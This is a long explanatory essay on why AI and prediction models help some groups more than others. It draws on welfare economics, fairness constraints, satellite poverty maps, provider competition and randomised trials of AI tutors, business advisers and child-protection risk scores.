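Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat. The model gives each patient a score, which is the estimated probability that the patient is ill, and the hospital treats everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. If treatment improves an ill patient's quality of life by 30 points and costs a healthy patient 10 points through side effects, treating someone who is ill with probability p changes expected utility by

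30p − 10(1 − p).

This is positive if p is above 25%, so 25% is the best threshold. The table shows three groups before and after the hospital replaces an old model with a new one. For simplicity, everyone in a group has the same risk and gets the same score.

| Group | True risk | Old score | New score | Error | Decision | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% | falls from 20 points to 10 | treatment both times | 0 |
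| B | 40% | 20% | 30% | falls from 20 points to 10 | treatment only with the new model | +6 |
| C | 22% | 10% | 30% | falls from 12 points to 8 | treatment only with the new model | −1.2 |

The error falls by 10 points for both A and B, but only B benefits, because the hospital already treated A's patients and a more accurate score doesn't change that. C is worse off despite the smaller error, because the new score is on the wrong side of the threshold. With a harsher treatment and a threshold of 45%, A's patients would cross the threshold and B's wouldn't, so the same two models would help A instead of B.

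Many programmes have a fixed number of places, so they rank people by score and help those at the top. Whether one person gets a place then depends on everyone else's score. If a new model detects need better in group B and B's members move up the list, members of group A can lose their places even though their own scores haven't changed.

Such a programme can reach more of the worst-off by predicting better or by adding places. Suppose an agency wants to help the poorest 100 of 1,000 households and has 100 places. Its ranking puts 50 of these households in the first hundred and another 20 in the second. Doubling the number of places would reach 70 of them without taking help away from anyone. A better model that put 70 in the first hundred would reach as many with no extra places, but 20 other households would lose help.

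Whether an additional place or better information helps more depends on where the poorest households that the programme misses fall in the model's ranking. The probability that an additional place reaches one of the poorest households equals their share among the households just past the cut-off. That share is high while the programme is small, and it drops once the programme has reached everyone the model can easily identify. The remaining poor households are then scattered far down the list, and better information about them helps more than another place.

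### Adding up the welfare of different people

A change that helps B and harms C requires some way to compare the two. The standard approach in economics is a weighted sum of utilities, which Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, apply to classifiers:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. The welfare function named after the philosopher John Rawls puts all the weight on whoever has the lowest utility.

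Hu and Chen prove that the decisions of any error-minimising classifier also maximise total welfare under some set of weights on people's welfare. Developers who only minimise error therefore implicitly choose how much each person's welfare counts. For a divisible good, a person's implied weight is inversely proportional to how much they would gain from a little more of it. If another dollar would help a poor household four times as much as a rich one, the current split is optimal only if the poor household's welfare counts a quarter as much as the rich one's.

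Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, take their weights from a thought experiment by Rawls. Imagine that you will be one of the people a model makes decisions about, but you don't know which one. A cautious person in that position would want a high average but would also worry about ending up at the bottom. The measure is the expected utility of a randomly chosen person,

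average of bᵢ^α, with α between 0 and 1,

where bᵢ is the benefit that person i gets from the model. Because α is below 1, each additional unit of benefit adds less utility than the one before. The table applies the measure, with α = 0.5, to four hypothetical models from the paper that each affect five people.

| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.894 |
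| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

When two distributions have the same average benefit, the measure ranks the more equal one higher, so A ranks above B and C above D. But it also ranks D well above A, whereas a measure of inequality alone would rank A higher. Moving from A to D lowers one person's benefit by 0.02 and raises each of the other four by between 0.1 and 0.5. A requirement that nobody lose would rule out that move, and so would the Rawlsian function, since the lowest benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.78.

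Heidari and colleagues build the measure into training by minimising error while requiring a minimum level of welfare. Accuracy fell further as they raised the minimum or assumed more caution, but the differences between groups in false positives and false negatives consistently shrank. The method's weakness is its definition of benefit, which compares what the model predicts for a person with what the person deserves. A model that overestimates everyone's salary would score very well on this measure, even though an employer would have to pay the extra money.

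### Parity that helps nobody

A limit on the gap between groups can leave every group worse off, whereas levelling down harms only the better-served group. Hu and Chen measure a group's utility by how many of its members receive a favourable decision, such as a loan. Suppose a lender's most accurate model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. A regulator then limits the gap to five percentage points. If the lender switches to the most accurate model within that limit, it may approve only 45 applicants from A and 40 from B. Fifteen people in A and ten in B lose their loans, and nobody gains one.

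This can happen because neither the limit nor the lender's objective rewards approvals in themselves. Hu and Chen prove that for support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary), whenever such a limit affects the choice of model, the regulator can tighten it in a way that makes neither group better off. In some cases, tightening it makes both worse off. The paper also demonstrates the problem on census income data.

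The proof shows that stricter parity can harm both groups, but not that it usually does. It also assumes that every approval benefits the applicant, which is doubtful for a loan the applicant can't repay. If the utilities counted defaults as harmful, some applicants who lost approvals might be better off.

### When a better average hides a loss

Medical researchers often judge a prediction model by its net benefit, which combines correct and false alarms into one number:

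net benefit = (true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / number of patients,

where t is the treatment threshold. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating an ill one. Net benefit therefore uses the benefit of treating one ill patient as its unit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, point out that this unit can have a different value in each group, so that averaging over groups is like adding dollars to euros.

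In the paper's example, two groups have 100,000 people each, and half of each group is ill. The model raises a false alarm for 2% of the healthy people in each group. The hospital can use the model or treat everyone.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill people whom the model finds | 90% | 98% |
| Benefit of treating an ill person | 60 points | 45 points |
| Harm of treating a healthy person | 4 points | 3 points |
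| Best threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Net benefit of the model minus that of treating everyone | −0.0173 | +0.0227 |
| Difference in average utility | −1.04 points | +1.02 points |

Averaged over both groups, the model's net benefit is 0.0027 higher than that of treating everyone. But each unit of net benefit is worth 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2, so average utility is lower with the model, though by only 0.01 points on a 100-point scale. The results by group are more useful because they suggest a third policy. If the hospital treats everyone in group 1 and uses the model only in group 2, average utility rises by 0.51 points.

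A reversal like this can happen only if the model helps some groups and harms others. Wang and colleagues looked for one in SCORE2, a model that predicts Europeans' ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. They assumed that doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people whose predicted risk is above 3%. Compared with treating everyone, using SCORE2 had a net benefit 0.00345 higher for women and 0.00160 lower for men. It would therefore reduce total utility if each unit of net benefit were worth more than 0.00345/0.00160 = 2.16 times as much to men as to women. Trials suggest a ratio of 1.87, since the drugs cut the risk of such events by 28% in men and 15% in women. At that ratio SCORE2 still increases total utility, but it would reduce it if the drugs cut women's risk by only 12%.

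The team chose the 3% threshold because it produces opposite results for the two sexes, and SCORE2's poor result for men may come from systematic errors in its risk estimates, which developers could correct. The case therefore shows that the error is possible, not that it is common. The proposed remedy also raises an ethical difficulty, because adding up utilities gives less weight to a group whose members benefit less from treatment, even if the cause is an existing disadvantage. Someone who objects can give the group a larger welfare weight, but must then defend that weight.

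### Poverty maps and simulated aid

Governments often want to send aid to the poorest places but have no recent survey of most of them. Poverty maps fill these gaps using a model that learns from the surveyed places how wealth relates to satellite images, then estimates wealth everywhere else. Such maps have already helped direct aid in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They described each image with 4,000 numbers from a network with fixed random weights, so the network was not pretrained. They trained a linear model to predict wealth from these numbers in three quarters of a country's regions and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100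 random splits per country.

They also simulated aid programmes that choose the 20% of regions with the lowest predicted wealth. The ranges in the table cover the ten countries. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the map ranks regions in exactly the right order.

| Regions compared | Rank correlation with measured wealth | Share of the poorest fifth that receives aid |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.71 to 0.83 | 54% to 71% |
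| Urban only | 0.51 to 0.74 | 46% to 65% |
| Rural only | 0.40 to 0.82 | 38% to 73% |

In every country, the map was clearly worse at ranking either the urban or the rural regions by wealth than at ranking the whole country. Rural areas were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban areas were harder in the other seven. This is probably because towns are easy to recognise from above and tend to be richer than the countryside, so a map can do well nationally just by telling the two apart. But part of the drop would occur with any map, because wealth usually varies less within towns or within the countryside than across a whole country, so errors of the same size change the ranking more.

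Aid for the poorest fifth nationwide also went to the wrong kind of area. In eight countries, rural regions received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with true wealth data. In the Philippines and the United States, they received 2 to 3 points more. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to two errors that work in opposite directions:

- A model that is unsure of a region predicts something close to the average. This makes poor rural regions look richer than they are, so they miss out on aid.
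- A model that relies on buildings and roads as signs of wealth overlooks poor neighbourhoods in towns. This matters most where many towns are poor, and the link between wealth and urban life was unusually weak in the United States and the Philippines.

To check this, the team replaced the map with true wealth plus random noise of the same average size as the map's errors. The noise reproduced the first error, and in most countries it made rural regions look even richer than the map did. But in the United States and the Philippines, the noise shifted aid away from rural regions, while the map shifted it towards them. So something specific to satellite images must cause the second error.

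Two simple corrections helped. The first adds one constant to all urban predictions and a different constant to all rural ones, so that each group's average is right. It brought most countries closer to the correct split but moved the Philippines and the United States further from it, because it addresses the wrong error there. The second sets separate thresholds for urban and rural areas, so that each gets its proper share of aid, and it worked in all ten countries. Both corrections require a reliable record of which regions are urban. Neither helped much when the team guessed this from the same images.

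Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, found similar weaknesses in a poverty map of Sri Lanka that they built from satellite data and mobile phone records for 13,985 small districts. They did not test a pretrained image model. The map identified 83% of the poorest quarter of districts, while ranking districts by how dark they are at night identified 45%. When they withheld a whole province from training, the map identified 94% in the wealthy Western Province and 46% in the Northern Province, which had been through a civil war. Rank correlation was 0.76 among rural districts and 0.52 among urban ones.

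One possible cause of the urban result is that the model had no examples of poor urban districts to learn from, since all 1,925 districts labelled as poor in the training data were rural. The label came from an index of housing and possessions. Of the 25 larger divisions that are poorest by official estimates of consumption, only 17 are also among the 25 poorest by this index. Even if the model predicted the index perfectly, about a third of the aid would go to different places than it would under the official estimates.

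### What a pretrained satellite model changes

Pretraining might help with both of the errors that Aiken and colleagues identified if it taught a model to recognise signs of poverty other than the absence of a town. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network, Tempov, on three million pairs of satellite images from about 250,000 settlements worldwide. Each pair shows the same place in different seasons of the same year. The network learned to represent both images similarly, which forces it to ignore temporary changes such as the colour of the fields. The team then used LoRA to adapt it to predict household wealth.

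Tempov was more accurate than every other model tested, including several pretrained ones. In Malawi and Mozambique, where census data are plentiful, it explained between 73% and 87% of the variation in wealth between places. In Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, where surveys are far sparser, it explained 66% on average. Starting from an older census in Malawi, it needed only 144 new survey samples to match other pretrained models that had ten times as many. These results support the argument that pretraining helps most where local data are scarce, but only at the level of whole countries.

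Zheng and colleagues report accuracy by country and year, but not separately for urban and rural areas or for poor and rich ones. It is therefore unknown whether Tempov finds the urban poor any better than the random features did. Its training rule gives some reason for concern. For each place, Tempov predicts both wealth and its own uncertainty σ², and adaptation minimises

log σ² + (true wealth − predicted wealth)² / σ².

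An error counts a quarter as much in a place where σ² is four times as large. The team designed this weighting to limit the influence of unreliable survey data. But if poor neighbourhoods in rich cities are hard to predict because they are unusual, the same rule would give less weight to errors there. This would be easy to test by comparing Tempov's errors across areas.

There is more direct evidence that pretraining doesn't remove the pull towards the average. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) took a network pretrained on satellite images and fine-tuned it to predict a wealth index from 0 to 100 in about 69,000 African neighbourhoods and villages. Its predictions explained about 75% of the variation in wealth, but they rose by only 0.79 points on average for each one-point rise in true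 wealth. For a village 20 points poorer than average, the network would therefore typically predict wealth only about 16 points below average.

This shrinkage also distorts evaluations of aid. If a programme raises wealth by 5 points, an evaluator who relies on the predictions will measure about 4. The simplest correction estimates the relationship on data that the model has not seen, as

prediction = k × true wealth + m,

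and then computes (prediction − m)/k. This restores the right scale but leaves every place in the same order, so it would not change who receives aid in a programme for the poorest fifth. It could change who falls below a fixed poverty line. The separate urban and rural constants of Aiken and colleagues, by contrast, can change the order.

Pettersson and colleagues also tried a training objective from earlier work that penalises the largest average error in any fifth of the wealth distribution. This is close to minimising worst-group error, with groups defined by wealth. The objective almost eliminated the shrinkage (the slope was 0.99), but the model then explained only 67% to 70% of the variation.

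### Aid decisions that allow for uncertainty

A model can explain much of the variation in wealth and still make large errors about particular places. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a satellite model that explains 75% of the variation in African wealth, then calculated a range for each neighbourhood that contains the true value 90% of the time. The typical range was 29 points wide. For a neighbourhood near the average, a range that wide runs from homes with simple floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

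With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's best guesses misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it, so the team let the method label neighbourhoods "indeterminate". The method measures the model's errors on a separate set of surveyed neighbourhoods, on each side of the line, and widens the model's predicted ranges just enough to keep both error rates at 5%. It classifies a neighbourhood as above or below the line only if the entire range is on one side, which was the case for 69% of neighbourhoods.

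The team then simulated aid programmes in 17 countries, using predictions from models trained only on other countries. A quarter of neighbourhoods in each country were eligible. The budget was 100 units per neighbourhood, and a survey that establishes whether one neighbourhood is eligible also cost 100. These assumptions make the basic trade-off easy to calculate:

| Strategy | Aid per eligible neighbourhood if none may miss out |
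|---|---|
| Divide the money equally among all neighbourhoods | 100 |
| Survey every neighbourhood first | 0, because the surveys use up the budget |
| Know in advance who is eligible | 400 |

The team's procedure, called SAFE, excludes neighbourhoods that are very likely to be above the line, gives aid directly to those very likely to be below it, and surveys some of the rest. It surveys the number that it estimates will leave the most aid per eligible recipient. On average, SAFE delivered more than any other feasible strategy. The more eligible neighbourhoods the team allowed it to miss, the closer it came to the result with perfect knowledge. Its advantage depends on the price of surveys, because if they cost almost nothing, surveying everyone would be nearly ideal and a satellite model would add little.

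SAFE limits the share of eligible neighbourhoods that miss out overall, but not the share that miss out in each group. Suppose the limit is 5% and a fifth of eligible neighbourhoods are urban. The programme could miss 2% of rural and 17% of urban eligible neighbourhoods and still comply, since 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. In the simulations, SAFE sent many of its surveys to towns and their outskirts, which should help find the urban poor. Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating the method separately for each group, which requires survey data from each.

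They also acknowledge that a fixed poverty line is a crude stand-in for utility. Aid to a neighbourhood just above the line counts as waste, even though its residents may need the money almost as much as those just below it. Missing the poorest neighbourhood counts no more than missing one at 19.9 points. A welfare function with decreasing returns, like the one Heidari and colleagues use, would treat these cases differently.

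### When providers compete for users

All of these simulations have a single decision-maker, but many people can choose among several companies, which may have adapted the same pretrained model in different ways. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that when companies compete for users, a better pretrained model can leave those users with worse predictions.

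The smallest case has three providers and a yes-or-no question. The right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for 40%. Each user goes to a provider that gives the right answer, choosing at random if there are several. Each provider wants as many users as possible.

At first, the model's description of users contains no useful information, so a provider must give everyone the same answer. A single provider would say "yes" and be wrong for 40% of users. If three competing providers all said "yes", each would get a third of the users. One of them can do better by saying "no" and attracting the 40% for whom "yes" is wrong. Every user then gets the right answer from one of the providers.

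A better model then divides the users into two equally large types. The right answer is "yes" for 40% of the first type and 80% of the second. The lowest error a single provider can achieve falls from 40% to 30%, the average of 40% and 20%. With three providers, one still gives the first type the rarer answer. All three say "yes" to the second type, because a provider that switched to "no" would attract 20% of those users instead of a third. The share of all users who get a wrong answer therefore rises from 0 to 10%, and these are the users of the second type who need a "no".

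In general, with m equal providers, somebody offers the rarer answer for a type of user only if more than 1/m of that type need it. If α is the share who need it, the users' loss is

average over all users of (α if α is below 1/m, otherwise 0).

With three providers and one type of user, the loss is zero at α = 0.34, jumps to 0.32 at α = 0.32, and then falls as the model improves further. The loss is therefore greatest when a minority has just become too small to be worth serving. With two equal providers, this jump doesn't occur, because α can't exceed one half and a better model always reduces the loss.

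Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with real photos. Simulated providers trained simple classifiers on image descriptions from five networks pretrained on ImageNet. A single provider's error fell from the weakest network to the strongest, but the users' loss under competition did not. When two providers had unequal reputations, the users' loss could rise as the model improved in one of three artificial settings, but not in the other two.

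Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, reach a more cheerful conclusion with a similar model, in which competition improves users' welfare. They show that the market share of provider 1, when it competes with provider 2, is

½ × (share of users for whom 1 is right + share for whom only 1 is right).

Suppose two providers compete for users, and each can use one of two classifiers. The first is right for 80% of users, the second is right for 75%, and at least one of them is right for 95%. If both providers use the first, each gets 40% of users. If one provider switches to the second, it gets the 15% of users for whom only the second is right and half of the 60% for whom both are right, or 45% in total. It gains users by choosing the less accurate classifier, and the share of users with a correct prediction rises from 80% to 95%. In experiments, welfare usually reached its maximum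 with only a few providers, after each had updated its model once.

The two results are compatible. Einav and Rosenfeld study what happens when providers respond to competitors, while Jagadeesan and colleagues study what happens when the underlying model improves. In the formula above, users' loss under competition is never higher than the error of the best single provider, so a better model can reduce the advantage that competition gives users but cannot make it negative.

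Both papers assume that users can find a provider that is right for them. This is plausible for speech recognition, where speakers can try several products and see which one makes the fewest mistakes. It is less plausible for medical diagnosis, because patients would need to know their diagnosis already to tell which model was right. If users in the three-provider example chose at random among the same predictions, the better model would reduce their error rate from 47% to 33%, and the paradox would disappear.

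## Field trials of who benefits from using AI

In a field trial, researchers can observe what people do with a system instead of assuming how they act on its predictions. Most trials compare AI with no AI or with older software, so they rarely show how much of a group's benefit comes from pretraining.

### How a trial estimates an effect for each group

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin to decide which patients take home a transcript of their consultation, and later scores how well each patient follows the treatment. On average, the coin makes the two sets of patients alike in everything except the transcript. The same is true within each group, so the effect for Chittagong speakers is the average score of those who got a transcript minus the average score of those who didn't. Researchers usually estimate the effects for both groups with a single equation,

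outcome = a + b × access + c × group + d × access × group,

where access is 1 for people who have the system and 0 for the rest, and group is 1 for Chittagong speakers and 0 for everyone else. The effect is b + d for Chittagong speakers and b for the others. Statisticians call d, the difference between the two effects, an interaction.

Interactions are usually much harder to measure than average effects. If N people take part, half of them have access and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ, then

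standard error of the average effect = 2σ / √N, and

standard error of d = 2σ / √(N × q × (1 − q)),

where q is the group's share of the participants. When the two groups are equally large, the standard error of d is twice that of the average effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to measure both equally well. If Chittagong speakers make up 20% of 1,000 patients, the standard errors are 0.06 standard deviations for the average effect and 0.16 for d. The two effects would have to differ by about 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

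Testing each group separately doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the effect is 0.20 for one group, with a standard error of 0.08, and 0.12 for another, with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.13, which could easily be chance.

Researchers also need to choose the groups in advance. If they make ten independent comparisons and no real differences exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. They must also define the groups by traits that people had before the trial, not by how people used the system. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher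 than similar students who solved fewer. But keen students may practise more and also do better in tests, so this comparison can't show that Goblins helped.

### Students

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students at 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs with a version of Gemini that mostly asks guiding questions. Their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49) compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

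Stronger students benefited more from Gemini. The fitted line gives a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations for students with an average maths score before the trial, 0.45 for those who scored one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for those one below. So Gemini widened the gap between strong and weak students, although it probably didn't lower most weaker students' scores. The table shows how much the benefit differed between other groups, in standard deviations.

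| Comparison | Difference in benefit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each standard deviation of earlier maths score | +0.20 | 0.06 |
| Each standard deviation of earlier reading score | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| Girls compared with boys | +0.08 | 0.09 |
| Students older than usual for their grade, compared with others | +0.04 | 0.07 |
| Grade 8 compared with grade 7 | +0.43 | 0.14 |

Most of these standard errors are smaller than the average effect's standard error of 0.12, which is unexpected given the formula above. This is because the researchers randomised whole classes. If the better teachers happened to get Gemini, the average effect would look too large, but girls and boys in the same class would benefit alike from the better teacher. This kind of luck largely cancels out in comparisons within classes, but not between grades, which are taught separately.

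Grade 8 students gained 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 students lost 0.08. The loss is statistically significant, but it is based on only 16 classes, and standard errors from so few classes are often too small. Grade 8 students probably started with higher maths scores, so the main finding, that stronger students gained more, may partly reflect the difference between grades. Google tested the two differences in separate models, so its results don't show how much of the advantage is due to grade.

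Google suspects that a lack of motivation, reading skills and computer skills holds weaker students back. The reading result doesn't support the idea that poor reading is a barrier, though weak readers may have relied on their partners.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial with students who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, these students practised on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year.

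Oreopoulos and Low compared the effects by sex, race, family income, special-education status, grade and earlier achievement. They found no statistically significant differences, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects were equal. The benefit per term was 0.037 standard deviations for students who didn't qualify for free or reduced-price school meals and 0.005 higher for those who did, with a margin of error of about 0.04 on the difference. The poorer students may therefore have gained twice as much as the others, or almost nothing. The trial is also a poor test of whether strong students benefit more, because it included only students who were behind.

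The results provide even less evidence about the AI tutor itself. Nearly all students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly assigned half of 30 instructors to add a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The estimated drop was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college as for other students. The trial found little evidence of other differences between groups.

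The tutor probably didn't cause losses this large. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the whole loss came from these students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%. Chance differences in teaching or grading more plausibly explain at least part of the result, since each group had only 15 instructors. Comparing first-generation students with their classmates partly cancels out these differences, but a strict grader may lower the marks of less prepared students more than those of others.

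Other university courses have had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students' scores, mostly on supervised paper exams, rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The Maryland tutor gave direct answers unless the instructor changed the setting, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Whether a group gains or loses could easily depend on the design.

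### Workers and business owners

The two best-known studies of AI at work found different effects on weaker performers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask an adviser built on GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The adviser had no statistically significant effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse.

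Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. On average, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour with it. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most skilled hardly improved. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the study mostly compares agents who already had it with those still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the difference between the skill groups is large.

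The most likely explanation is that the assistant supplied a skill that weaker agents lacked, while the Kenyan adviser required a skill that weaker owners lacked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits because it had learned from their conversations. A novice could send a suggested reply almost unchanged. In Kenya, strong and weak performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference in outcomes to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

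The same advice can help one shop owner and hurt another. Suppose an adviser suggests several ideas, each of which would either raise or lower a shop's profit by 20%. An owner who picks a good idea 80% of the time gains 12% on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20), while one who picks a good idea 40% of the time loses 4% on average. If the adviser offered only good ideas, both would gain 20%.

A trial of Tutor CoPilot, which gives human tutors expert-like suggestions during live online maths sessions, also fits this explanation. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes the trial, which included 783 tutors. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the tool raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most. Like the customer-support agents, these tutors got specific suggestions for the conversation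 they were in.

Students who work with a chatbot are more like the Kenyan owners, since they have to know what to ask and what to do with the answer. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants to use it as a tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. Only 14.5% of the messages in the Tennessee trial contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The need for these skills may also be why stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone, but the trials differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

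### Families reported to child protection

AI often affects people other than its users. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 that reflected how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children.

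The score came from a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted facts about a family and converts the total into a probability. Its developers trained it for this one task on about 500,000 records from the same state. The model was not pretrained, so the trial is evidence about how prediction tools affect different groups, but not about pretrained models.

Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The workers didn't investigate more families overall or simply pick the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what the new report added.

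Harm appeared to decrease most for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. It also decreased for the other children, but by less. The estimated gaps between the groups shrank by 50% to 80%, though none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, but Grimon and Mills now explain that a software error produced that result.

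The evidence is weakest for Black children, who made up only 3.6% of the sample. By the formula above, the standard error of their interaction would be about five times that of the average effect, so only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. The trial did find a large change in who was investigated. Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with such scores when workers did not have the tool, but the rates were similar when they did. Investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, so fewer of them may benefit families if the children are safe. Grimon and Mills found no increase in harm among these children, but some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 members, too few to rule out an increase.

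### Three causes of unequal benefit

A group may benefit less from AI because the model works worse on its data, because its members use the model with less skill, or because fewer of them have access to it or choose to use it. If a system affects only the people who use it, then

average effect on a group = share who use it × average effect on users.

Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B use an AI tutor, and it raises every user's score by 0.3 standard deviations. The average effect across everyone in the group, including non-users, is 0.24 standard deviations for A and 0.12 for B, even though the tutor works equally well for users in both. Access and willingness determine how many people use the tutor. Model quality and user skill both determine how much it helps each user, so a trial can't separate their effects without more information.

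| Trial | Quality of the model for each group | Skill in using it | Access and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | not separated from skill | not separated from quality | equal access during set lessons |
| Tennessee | not isolated | not isolated | equal access, but little use of the tutor |
| Maryland | not isolated | not isolated | equal access within classes, but unequal use |
| Kenya | similar advice for strong and weak performers | the most likely cause | equal offer of access |
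| Child protection | scores predicted harm in all the main groups | concerns the workers, not the families | workers recorded the score in at least 73% of decisions |

The Kenyan trial comes closest to isolating skill, because the researchers could compare the questions and the advice. But the same advice may still suit one business better than another. For example, borrowing money to buy more stock might help a busy shop but ruin a struggling one, and the harm would be partly due to advice that didn't account for the difference.

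In Sierra Leone, students shared devices, so Google couldn't link conversations to individual scores. Weaker students may have asked worse questions, or Gemini may have explained things less well to them. Audits have found that some chatbots answer less accurately when a user appears to be less educated, so the second possibility is worth testing.

None of these trials measures how much inequality comes from unequal access in ordinary life, because the researchers gave all groups the same access. In Sierra Leone, the researchers provided devices and stationed an assistant at every school to keep them charged and working. Schools without that help may benefit much less. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research in which advantaged families were more likely to take up optional educational resources.

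People with equal access to an AI tool may not use it equally, or may hardly use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who were supposed to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside for it. Assigning human tutors to encourage them added only one to four minutes of use a week.

Disadvantaged students sometimes use AI more than their peers. At Maryland, Hispanic students were more likely to use the tutor than white students were, and students with the lowest high-school grades generally used it more than students with higher grades. Barshay reports that Goblins reached many students who were still learning English or had disabilities. Jing Liu, who led both studies, suspects this was because students could talk to Goblins aloud, in several languages.

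To separate the three causes, researchers would have to randomise each of them. The clinic could randomly assign its doctors either a standard recogniser or one adapted to local dialects, and independently train a random half of them to check transcripts for errors. If the adapted recogniser helped Chittagong patients more than others, the standard model's poor fit to their speech would be one cause of the inequality. If the training helped them more, the doctors' skill would be another cause. Researchers could measure the effect of access by offering recognisers to randomly chosen clinics that have none, and the gain from pretraining by adding a recogniser trained from scratch to the comparison. Comparing any of these effects between groups would take larger samples than most existing trials have.
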